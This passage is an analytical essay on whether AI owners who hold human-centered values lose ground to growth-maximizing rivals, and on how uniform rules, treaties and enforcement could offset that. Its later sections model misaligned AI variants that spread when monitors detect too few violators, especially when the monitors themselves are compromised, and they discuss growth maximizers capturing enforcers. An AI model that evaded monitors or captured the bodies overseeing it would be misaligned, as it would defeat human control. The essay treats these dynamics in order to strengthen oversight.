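British labor controls only partly fit this. Hansard's *Control of Labour* shows that 8,714,000 people were still under Essential Work Orders on September 30, 1945, slightly more than before Germany surrendered. The number fell to about 2.9 million in May 1946, according to Hansard's *Essential Work Orders*. It was due to reach 232,000 by January 1947, 97% below the September 1945 figure. When the minister announced this, an opposition member still called the orders "a very grave infringement on natural liberties" and asked when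 the last would end.

But during an economic crisis in the autumn of 1947, the government used its wartime powers to control hiring again, and did so until 1950. The strike restrictions lasted until 1951. Pubs in England had to close in the afternoon until 1988, and a 1939 regulation that lets troops do urgent civilian work became permanent in 1964. The Soviet Union, where nobody could vote the government out, didn't formally repeal its decree against quitting until 1956.

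War also widened rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. That year President Wilson urged the Senate to approve women's suffrage as a war measure. In 1942, with the Second World War still undecided, the Beveridge Report proposed the insurance system on which Britain built much of its welfare state. The American GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans' education. American unions gained members and benefits during the war, according to the University of Groningen's *The Post-War Period*, but Congress restricted unions in 1947 after a wave of strikes that, according to the National WWII Museum, involved more than five million people.

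These gains are consistent with Higgs's argument, which was about the size of government, since a larger government can pay pensions as well as censor newspapers. They also show that the ratchet can work in people's favor. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't. Governments that had conscripted poor men faced demands to make the rich contribute more money.

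### Ukraine's wartime labor law

Ukraine passed a law on wartime employment on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. According to Avellum's *Labour Rights During Martial Law May Be Limited* (2022), employers could suspend parts of collective agreements, and could suspend a job altogether if the war made the work impossible. Russia was supposed to reimburse the lost wages.

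Most of the restrictions were still in force in October 2026, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Держпраці нагадала про особливості трудових відносин у воєнний час* (2026). Staff at critical infrastructure may have to work 60 hours a week for proportionally higher pay, and employers can cut weekly rest to 24 hours. Sixty hours with a day off is close to the schedule at which output peaked among the munitions workers Pencavel studied. Employers still can't put pregnant women or mothers of babies on night shifts without their consent. That protection probably hinders the war effort very little, since it affects few workers at any one time.

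Ukraine has restored some workers' rights while the war continues. Amendments limited job suspensions to 60 days unless both sides agree to extend them, and barred employers from firing people for absence if their workplace is in a combat area (WTS Consulting, *Changes to the organization of labor relations under martial law*, 2025). In June 2026, ForUA's *КСУ* reported that the Constitutional Court had struck down limits on paid leave for minors and disabled people.

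The rest of the wartime rules are due to expire with martial law, but unions fear that employers will try to make them permanent, according to *Ukraine: changes to labour regulations dismantle workers’ rights*. A new labor code could settle the matter. The government resubmitted its draft to parliament in September. *Українцям готують нові умови працевлаштування* (Капустинська, 2026) describes the draft as a replacement for the Soviet-era code of 1971 that would bring Ukraine closer to EU standards.

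### Why protections survived or returned

Governments in these wars mostly kept protections that were a small burden compared with the danger they faced. The treatment of enemy civilians fits this pattern. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, but by 1942 Britain was deliberately attacking the morale of people in German cities. Yet none of the three used poison gas in battle against the others, even when Germany was close to collapse. Each had gas and expected retaliation, so breaking the rule offered little advantage. Japan used gas in China, which couldn't retaliate with gas of its own. The internment of Japanese Americans is the main exception, because leaving them free would have done the country almost no harm.

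A human-centered AI owner might likewise suspend costly protections during a dangerous contest and restore them afterwards. This would make the values tax temporary, but wars have a recognizable end date, and competition for resources may not. The owner would also need a reason to restore the protections. Britain, the United States and Ukraine all needed their people to dig coal, make weapons and fight, and British voters could remove a government that kept its emergency powers too long. An owner with automated mines, factories and armies could keep its emergency rules without losing any workers or soldiers.

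## Do competitors who accept extra costs disappear?

Countries at war suspended costly protections because they feared defeat. A firm with extra costs can gradually lose customers and investors until it closes. Economists have tested how often this happens, mostly by studying employers who pay extra to act on a prejudice.

### Employers who pay for a prejudice

Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that prejudiced employers give up income to avoid certain workers. Suppose many employers avoid black workers, so black workers cost $20 an hour while equally productive white workers cost $22. An employer who hires only white workers then pays 10% more for labor than a competitor who hires only black workers. If labor is half of the competitor's costs, the prejudiced employer's total costs are 5% higher, which could wipe out the profits of a shop or restaurant. Kenneth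 Arrow concluded in 1973 that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive".

A firm that pays extra to hire only white workers bears a cost with the same form as a values tax, though its preference is a bad one. But that cost can shrink as other firms hire more black workers and bid up their wages. Once the wage gap closes, a firm that hires only white workers pays nothing extra. A growth maximizer's success doesn't reduce the cost of honesty in this way.

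In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) tested Becker's prediction in New York City. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent a white, a black and a Latino man with equivalent invented résumés to apply for the same jobs. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%. Pager later looked up 139 of the employers in a business database. By 2010, 36% of those that had discriminated against the black applicant had closed, compared with 17% of the others. Adjusting for size, sales or industry hardly changed the gap.

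The 36% is only 12 of 33 employers, so a few more or fewer closures would change the result a lot. Pager also warns that employers who hire on gut feeling may manage their money badly, in which case prejudice would be a sign of bad management rather than the cause of the closures.

Even taken at face value, the result shows that selection is slow. Firms that discriminated made up 24% of the employers in 2004 and 19% of those still in business in 2010, after a severe recession. At that pace, their share would take until about 2044 to fall to 5%, even if no new firm discriminated.

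Weber and Zulehner's *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2009) found something similar among Austrian start-ups. Those that began with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months sooner than those with a median share. If women simply did the same work for less pay, start-ups with the most women should have outlasted the median ones, but they didn't. A companion paper, *Female Hires and the Success of Start-Up Firms* (2009), suggests that mixed leadership helps a young firm, so the firms that avoided women may have missed out on skills as well as cheaper labor.

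The surviving start-ups that had few women hired more women over time. Competition had changed these firms' behavior without removing them. That was good in this case, but a human-centered AI owner could likewise stay in business by giving up whatever had made it human-centered.

### Costly organizations that last

Many organizations that don't put profit first have lasted for generations. About 57% of American community hospitals were nonprofit in 1975, and about 58% were in 2022. The for-profit share grew from 13% to 24% over the same period, mostly as the share of government hospitals fell.

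Nonprofit hospitals have a financial advantage because they pay no dividends and few taxes. The health research organization KFF valued their tax exemption at about $28 billion in 2020. They may also give up little for their values. In 2006, the Congressional Budget Office compared hospitals in five states and found that care nobody paid for made up 4.7% of expenses at nonprofit hospitals and 4.2% at for-profit ones.

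Worker cooperatives also seem to survive well. Gabriel Burdín followed firms in Uruguay from 1997 to 2009 and found that cooperatives were roughly 30% less likely to close than conventional firms. Yet they remain a tiny part of almost every economy, because few people start them and outside investors can't buy control. An AI owner with human-centered values could likewise survive indefinitely with a negligible share of the world's wealth.

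Family firms are closer to Becker's employers, because many of them prefer a relative to a better manager. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that choosing a new chief executive from the family, rather than an outsider, lowered a Danish firm's operating return on assets by at least 4 percentage points. Yet family firms are still the most common kind in the world. Founders keep starting new ones, and a family that owns its firm outright can accept a low return as long as the firm pays its bills.

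### How maximizing profit can ruin a firm

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, showed that strict profit maximizers can be the ones that disappear. In their model, earnings vary randomly and a firm fails when it runs out of cash. A profit-maximizing owner wants the largest possible total of dividends, with later dividends counting for less than earlier ones. Once the firm's cash reserve reaches a certain level, the owner prefers a dividend now to a slightly safer firm, and so pays out any cash above that level. Eventually a run of bad years will be long enough to exhaust the reserve, so the firm is certain to fail. Firms that pay out less have some chance of surviving forever, and after a long time they make up nearly all the survivors.

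Suppose a firm has a reserve of 5, and each year it has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1. If the owner pays out everything above 5, the firm lasts 74 years on average. If the owner pays out nothing, the firm has an 87% chance of never failing.

A human-centered owner that takes money out of the firm every year to spend on people's welfare is closer to the profit maximizer that fails. A growth maximizer would leave that cash in the firm because it doesn't want dividends.

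Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* gives a different reason why a firm that maximizes its profit may not win. A firm with market power can do something that hurts itself a little and its competitors more. If two owners have 100 each, and one spends 1 to cost the other 3, the spiteful owner ends up ahead, 99 to 97. This doesn't work against a thousand small competitors, because the harm to each is too small to matter. It might work among two or three AI owners, and an owner that refuses to harm others for advantage couldn't respond the same way.

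### When selection is quick

A human-centered owner who pays a values tax loses share of total wealth slowly if the only penalty is slower growth. The table shows how long that owner would take to fall from owning half of all wealth to owning a tenth.

| Share of returns given up | Growth of the rival | Time if wealth doubles every 30 years | Time if wealth doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 220 e-foldings | 9,500 years | 320 years |
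| 5% | 44 e-foldings | 1,900 years | 63 years |
| 30% | 7.3 e-foldings | 320 years | 11 years |

The cases in the first two rows need more than the 31 e-foldings that the Sun's output allows, so growth within the solar system would end before selection had gone that far.

Competitors who accept extra costs disappear much faster when those costs turn a profit into a loss. A grocer that keeps 2 cents of every dollar in sales can't afford a principle that costs 3 cents per dollar, but a software company that keeps 30 cents can afford it for decades. Weak competition protects costly habits in the same way. Judith Hellerstein and colleagues, whose work Pager describes, found that factories with more women were more profitable, especially if they had market power. Over five years, though, this advantage had no visible effect on growth or changes of ownership.

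Luck also slows selection when there are few competitors. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, one grows 1 percentage point a year faster, and each one's wealth swings independently by about 20% a year. After 30 years, the slower owner has a 42% chance of being richer. With thousands of owners in each group, luck would mostly average out and the faster group would almost certainly be ahead.

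### Would AI's owners compete that hard?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives a lot of weight to the number of competitors. He points out that only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, so truthful AI would have few people to warn. He thinks these leaders probably face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain once by exploiting the other, but both do better over time by cooperating.

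Suppose two leaders each get 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. A leader who races alone gets 5 that year, but then the other races too, so each gets 1 a year from then on. If each values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, holding back is worth 30 in total and racing is worth 14, so cooperation is easy to sustain. But if racing alone might also win permanent dominance, worth 5 every year or 50 in total, racing is the better choice when the chance of winning is above 44%. Davidson's argument therefore depends on nobody being able to win with one surprise move.

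He guesses that extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI is about ten times more likely to cause a disaster than competition is to disempower all humans if AI is aligned. But even if humans kept power, every human-centered owner could still lose, leaving a few ruthless people with all of it. His argument addresses whether today's leaders stay in charge, but not whether they or their successors care about anyone else.

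Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. In that world, careful people start fewer AI companies because they dislike the business, and those who do start one adjust their beliefs until they feel comfortable. His confidence should fall if leaders keep racing after trustworthy AI has warned them of the consequences. Developers' conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in the autumn, but Anthropic had weakened its earlier promise because of its rivals.

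In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt argues that people may not need to coordinate. If they save and their AI represents them faithfully, they should keep roughly the share of wealth they started with. He puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world GDP. Another commenter replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take about 100% of today's GDP, though that would also be a small share if the economy grew a hundredfold.

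Greenblatt also imagines two AI companies in a winner-take-all race. One cares only about its AI's power, and the other wants its humans to stay in control. Luck gives either company a lead of up to three months. If the second company only has to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping people alive, it wins almost half the time. If it has to stop for a month, it wins a third of the time. In Greenblatt's example, the month represents work on alignment, but a month's delay for the sake of people or nature would reduce the company's chances just as much.

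Duvenaud replied that competition operates on many levels, so faithful AI may not be enough to prevent races to the bottom. He thinks the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. He imagines neighboring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or each might try to be the first to make a binding threat. The weaker side might also refuse a complicated deal because it expects the deal to reduce its power later. He isn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If AI advisers made agreements between rivals noticeably more common, that would count against his view.

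He also doubts that wealthy people keep their share automatically. He gave Wiblin the example of the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. But they declined slowly, and the historian William Rubinstein found that landowners were still more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. They could also have bought more railway and factory shares, as Greenblatt expects a good AI to do for its owner. A better test of his claim would be whether savers with excellent AI advisers keep up with the founders of the fastest-growing companies, which may not need to sell shares.

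MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about very fast growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Countries that take shortcuts on safety, ignore environmental protections or deny legal protection to digital beings could get ahead of those that don't. The winners could then make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Similarly, Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still benefits from that land.

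They also describe a disadvantage that has little to do with growth. A government that cares about its people can't credibly threaten to release a plague that would kill them too, but a group that doesn't care who dies can. That group could collect ransom without being more productive than the government.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write only that these pressures *could* favor the least conscientious, which makes the claim hard to refute. It would look weaker if careful countries kept their share of new industry during a period of very fast growth. They also see an opposing pressure. If a well-managed boom would make everyone enormously richer, leaders have less reason to risk it for a slightly larger share. That reasoning would appeal to a leader who wants to spend the money, but not to a growth maximizer.

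### Does anyone want only growth?

Carlsmith expects competition to push owners toward valuing power for its own sake, because those who do may have an edge over those who want it for something else. But he also thinks there is no single ranking of competitors. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and similarly, an owner well suited to a price war might lose a military war.

Biology gives some reason to think the pull toward pure growth can be weak. Natural selection has favored reproduction for billions of years, yet people use contraception and spend time on friendship and music. This is only modestly reassuring, because an AI owner could change its systems' goals in an afternoon, while evolution needed many generations.

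Conduct that looks like pure growth maximization can serve other ends. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway has paid one dividend under his control, in 1967, and reinvested its profits for decades. Buffett has pledged more than 99% of his fortune to charity. A rival watching only Berkshire's investments could not have told whether he wanted money for its own sake.

A rival can win without being a pure growth maximizer, as long as it gives up less of its returns than the human-centered owner does. Suppose each rival gives up a random share of its returns, from 0% to 20%, out of vanity, laziness or kindness. With three rivals, the least constrained gives up 5% on average. With 99 rivals, it gives up only 0.2% on average, which makes it almost a pure growth maximizer. A world with a few large owners is therefore less likely to contain a rival this close to pure growth maximizing, but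 if it does, that rival starts with a much larger share of the world's wealth.

How much such an owner could take depends partly on whether it can seize what others hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed an 80% chance that defense is easier than attack in space, because everything is far away and hard to reach. On that guess, unchecked growth maximizers would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack.

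The 20% expected loss counts only resources that maximizers could conquer. It leaves out any they might claim first, which strong defenses would help them keep. If they claimed 3% of all resources before anyone else arrived, and kept it even where defense is easy, the expected loss would rise to about 22%. If they claimed half, it would rise to 60%.

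## Can rules that bind everyone remove the cost?

Human-centered owners fall behind because they hold back and their rivals don't. If a law makes every owner hold back equally, none of them falls behind by doing so.

A uniform rule is a binding requirement that imposes the same cost on every competitor. Suppose such a rule costs each owner a fraction τ of its returns, perhaps by requiring all of them to leave some land wild. If both groups would otherwise grow at rate g, both now grow at (1 − τ)g, so the ratio of their wealth stays constant however large τ is.

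A rule that binds everyone still slows everyone's growth. If wealth would otherwise double every year, a rule that cuts the growth rate by 5% means that owners reach the limit set by the Sun's output after about 46 years instead of 44. Human-centered owners get something they want in return for the delay, but growth maximizers don't, so they will oppose the rule and, if it passes, look for ways around it.

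A rule also removes only the part of the values tax that it covers. Suppose two owners start equally rich, and the human-centered one gives up 8% of its returns while its rival gives up nothing. After the rival has grown by 31 e-foldings, the human-centered owner has about 8% of their combined wealth. If a law makes both give up 5%, and the human-centered owner still gives up 3 percentage points more, its share is 27% after the same amount of rival growth.

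Common rules can also settle who pays when several owners care about people. Each owner may want a forest to survive but prefer that someone else pay to protect it. Mohseni analyzes AIs that all care about humans to some degree and shows that an AI gives humans something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The most generous AIs therefore grow more slowly than the rest. If even one AI with resources cares too little, humans are eventually no better off than before AI. Human-centered owners who rely on one another's generosity could have the same problem.

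### How a uniform rule becomes unequal

Owners who obey the rule fall behind any owner it doesn't bind, just as they would if they held back voluntarily. Economists expected carbon rules to shift only a modest amount of emissions to places without such rules, but automated factories could move more easily than today's factories.

The same rule can also cost owners different amounts. If every developer has to spend $20 million a year on safety audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it and a company with $200 million loses 10%. This helps large owners, whatever their values. A growth maximizer will also have its AI search for the cheapest way to satisfy the rule's wording. If it complies for 2% of its returns, while a human-centered owner who respects the rule's purpose pays 5%, the human-centered owner still has a disadvantage of 3 percentage points.

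Some owners will break the rule and hide it. How much enforcement does it take to stop them from getting ahead?

### How much enforcement is enough?

Mohseni answers this for a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share x. Misaligned variants leave them nothing, but monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. For each unit of resources, an aligned variant keeps 1 − x and a misaligned one keeps 1 − qσ on average. The misaligned variants spread if and only if

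q × σ < x

The model is about AIs with different goals, but the same arithmetic applies to owners with obedient AI if their wealth grows in proportion to what they keep. If obeying a rule costs 5% of an owner's resources and regulators catch 20% of violators, they have to confiscate at least 25% of a violator's resources to deter violations. With 20% detection, even confiscating everything can't sustain a rule that costs more than 20%.

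The 5% and the 25% are both fractions of a year's returns. If a rule costs 5% of returns, and capital returns 5% a year, obeying it costs 0.25% of an owner's wealth, and taking 1.25% of a violator's wealth is enough to deter violations. If wealth doubles every year, regulators have to take 25% of what the violator had at the start of the year. Regulators therefore need to take a larger share of violators' wealth when growth is faster, unless they also catch violators faster.

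Weak enforcement does little harm if the rule lowers returns only slightly. Suppose violators start with 1% of all wealth and nobody ever punishes them. After 31 e-foldings, they hold about 4.5% of all wealth if the rule costs 5% of returns, but 99% if it costs 30%. These figures assume that everyone else keeps obeying, but owners who see violators getting richer may well start breaking the rule too.

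The condition changes if the monitors come from the population they monitor. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so detection falls as misaligned variants spread. If q₀ is the probability of detection when nobody is misaligned, the tipping point is

z = 1 − x / (σ × q₀)

where z is the misaligned share of the population. Below the tipping point, misaligned variants die out. Above it, they take over. The table applies this to a rule that costs 5%, with 20% detection at the start.

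| Share of a violator's resources that monitors confiscate | Share of violators above which they take over |
|---|---|
| 25% | Any share above zero |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% |

A penalty of 25% is just enough with independent monitors, but it leaves no margin when owners police each other. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sometimes double-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

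### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol shows how a rule can eventually bind everyone. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987 to limit CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later they also stopped selling CFCs to those countries and buying their products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would have fewer and fewer customers.

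Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and a fund paid for their extra costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions, which members rarely had to use, were essential because they made staying out more expensive as more countries joined.

The industry also came to accept the treaty. American manufacturers expected strict rules at home and preferred limits that would bind their foreign competitors too. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. Most human-centered rules for AI owners would probably have less support, because companies couldn't profit from selling substitutes for the practices those rules prohibit, such as seizing land.

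In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Because scientists could detect the violation in the air, the producers could not hide it by keeping inspectors away. AI training leaves no comparable trace that spreads around the world, although large data centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

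### Making outsiders pay

Climate treaties have done worse, partly because cutting carbon emissions costs far more than replacing CFCs. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon and put a tariff on everything they import from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, voluntary agreements achieved very little. Tariffs of a few percent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left some regions out.

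A self-interested outsider joins the club if exclusion would cost it more than the rule does. If trade with the club adds 3% to an owner's returns, the threat of losing it can make the owner accept a rule that costs 2% but not one that costs 5%. Highly automated owners will need less trade, so this threat will weaken as they grow.

The European Union has introduced a narrower measure than Nordhaus's club, a border charge that makes importers of products such as steel, cement and aluminum pay for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge took full effect on January 1, 2026. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The EU is also phasing out free permits for its own producers of these goods and is due to finish in 2034.

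The charge puts European and foreign steelmakers on equal terms inside the EU. It doesn't help European steelmakers compete in Brazil, where a foreign rival pays nothing for its emissions. But it does give other governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the money. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own carbon market.

A large market can sometimes spread its rules abroad without imposing a charge. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company selling in Europe has to meet European standards, and it may follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple switched the iPhone to that port worldwide in 2023.

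Software is easier to split by region. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty, but offered them elsewhere. A growth maximizer would make a separate version for the regulated market, or give up that market, whenever doing so cost less than obeying the rule everywhere.

### Rules for AI developers

The EU's AI Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024 and applies to any developer that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The act allows the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

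If the Commission catches a fifth of violations, a fine of 3% of revenue deters only violations that gain a company less than 0.6% of its revenue. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which could cost much more. But the act doesn't cover military AI, where competition may be most dangerous. In November 2025, partly out of concern for European companies' competitiveness, the Commission proposed a delay of a year or more to the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due in August 2026.

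The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's own plan for handling dangerous capabilities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers publish and carry out such plans. These laws may bind every large developer, but those that write weak plans have less to carry out.

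The federal government has so far preferred cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an agreement with the companies, and the vice president praised this approach (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The agreement is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same incentive as those in Gujarat.

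Senator Adam Schiff argued in September that independent monitors inside AI companies are promising but that Congress must require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

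| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

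The SAFE AI Act would do the most to spread the burden of human control equally among developers. It would let the regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A developer that wants people to approve important research decisions would then no longer fall behind American rivals that would rather automate them. The government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

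These bills mainly address dangerous AI, so they would equalize alignment taxes more than values taxes. None of them, as described, would make AI owners spare ecosystems or support people who can no longer earn a living. Other laws, such as land protection or a tax on AI profits, could do that, but they would also have to bind owners abroad.

A purely American law would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones. If American developers lead by 6 to 12 months, and a law slows them by 10% while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead lasts 5 to 10 years. If the law halves their speed, the lead lasts 1 to 2 years. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because they would slow down too.

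In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, according to the office of Representative Whitesides. Limits on advanced chips might help enforce an international agreement on pacing, but smuggling could undermine those limits. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it.

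### Using a majority while it lasts

Christiano's remedies, taxing savers and stopping the unscrupulous, depend on human-centered owners being the majority. A tax works well for consumption values. If human-centered owners spend 5% of their returns on people's welfare, the government can take 5% of everyone else's returns and spend it on the same thing. For a side constraint, such as not stealing, the majority needs to ban violations and set a penalty large enough to deter them.

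They have to do this while they are still strong enough. If human-centered owners start with 99% of all wealth and give up 30% of their returns, they lose their majority after about 15 e-foldings of their rivals' growth, or 22 years if wealth doubles every year. If they give up 5%, this takes 92 e-foldings, far more growth than the Sun's output allows. The time could be much shorter if a rival can win by force.

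Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about humans and AI. The terms of any commitment depend on who has power when the parties make it, so humans should secure binding promises while they can still halt the move to more capable, independent AI. Human-centered owners should likewise write common rules before their rivals can refuse them.

### The danger of strong enforcers

Carlsmith argues that someone who wants only growth has no reason to give up a wasteful method that speeds it. This seems right for waste that speeds growth, but a growth maximizer might still agree to avoid a war that would leave it smaller. It would also obey a rule, but only while the penalty was likely to reduce its growth more than obedience would.

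If such rivals can't be persuaded, the remaining option is to prevent them from arising or becoming strong. Carlsmith mentions limits on settling space, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He finds these measures frightening. An authority that can enforce them could become totalitarian. It could also be incompetent, or end the experiments through which people discover better technology and ways to live. It might also protect its members by keeping newcomers out, as a guild does.

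It might also fail, because it would have to foresee new kinds of competition and resist the same pressures among its own officials and departments. An audience member suggested that a civilization that restrains itself might one day meet aliens that haven't. Carlsmith agreed that such a civilization could lose, though he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet.

How much control is justified depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be terrible, but he isn't certain, because growth maximizers would still need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any sufficiently intelligent mind might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition from those who value only growth. When an audience member compared this to the limits that liberal democracies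 put on capitalism, Carlsmith largely agreed.

Democracies mostly regulate conduct, and AI owners could do the same. Officials can enforce a law against seizing land without finding out who wants only growth, which would be nearly impossible. The law also leaves a growth maximizer free to build and invent by permitted means, so it is much less oppressive than a ban on certain values, though regulators would still need to inspect data centers and factories.

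Even limited rules require someone strong enough to punish the largest owner, and a growth maximizer would try to take over that position. Mohseni argues that laws can protect humans who have lost their leverage only if whoever enforces the laws cares about humans, or if the AI has limits it can't break. Control of a bottleneck such as chips has the same weakness, because it gives power only to the group that controls it. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite in that position stays better off than before AI without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI hardly needs the elite. The rest of the population needs the AI's goodwill much earlier, and Mohseni treats whether the elite helps them as an alignment question about people.

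Dividing the enforcer's power would reduce this danger. One body could inspect AI owners, a second could decide on penalties, and courts could overrule both. But each division also gives a violator another chance to delay a penalty, and delay does more harm when wealth doubles every year. If an appeal takes three years, the violator can be eight times as rich by the time it ends, so a fine fixed at the start would take only one-eighth of the share of its wealth that it would have taken then. Setting the fine as a percentage of current wealth would fix this, as long as the court can still collect it.
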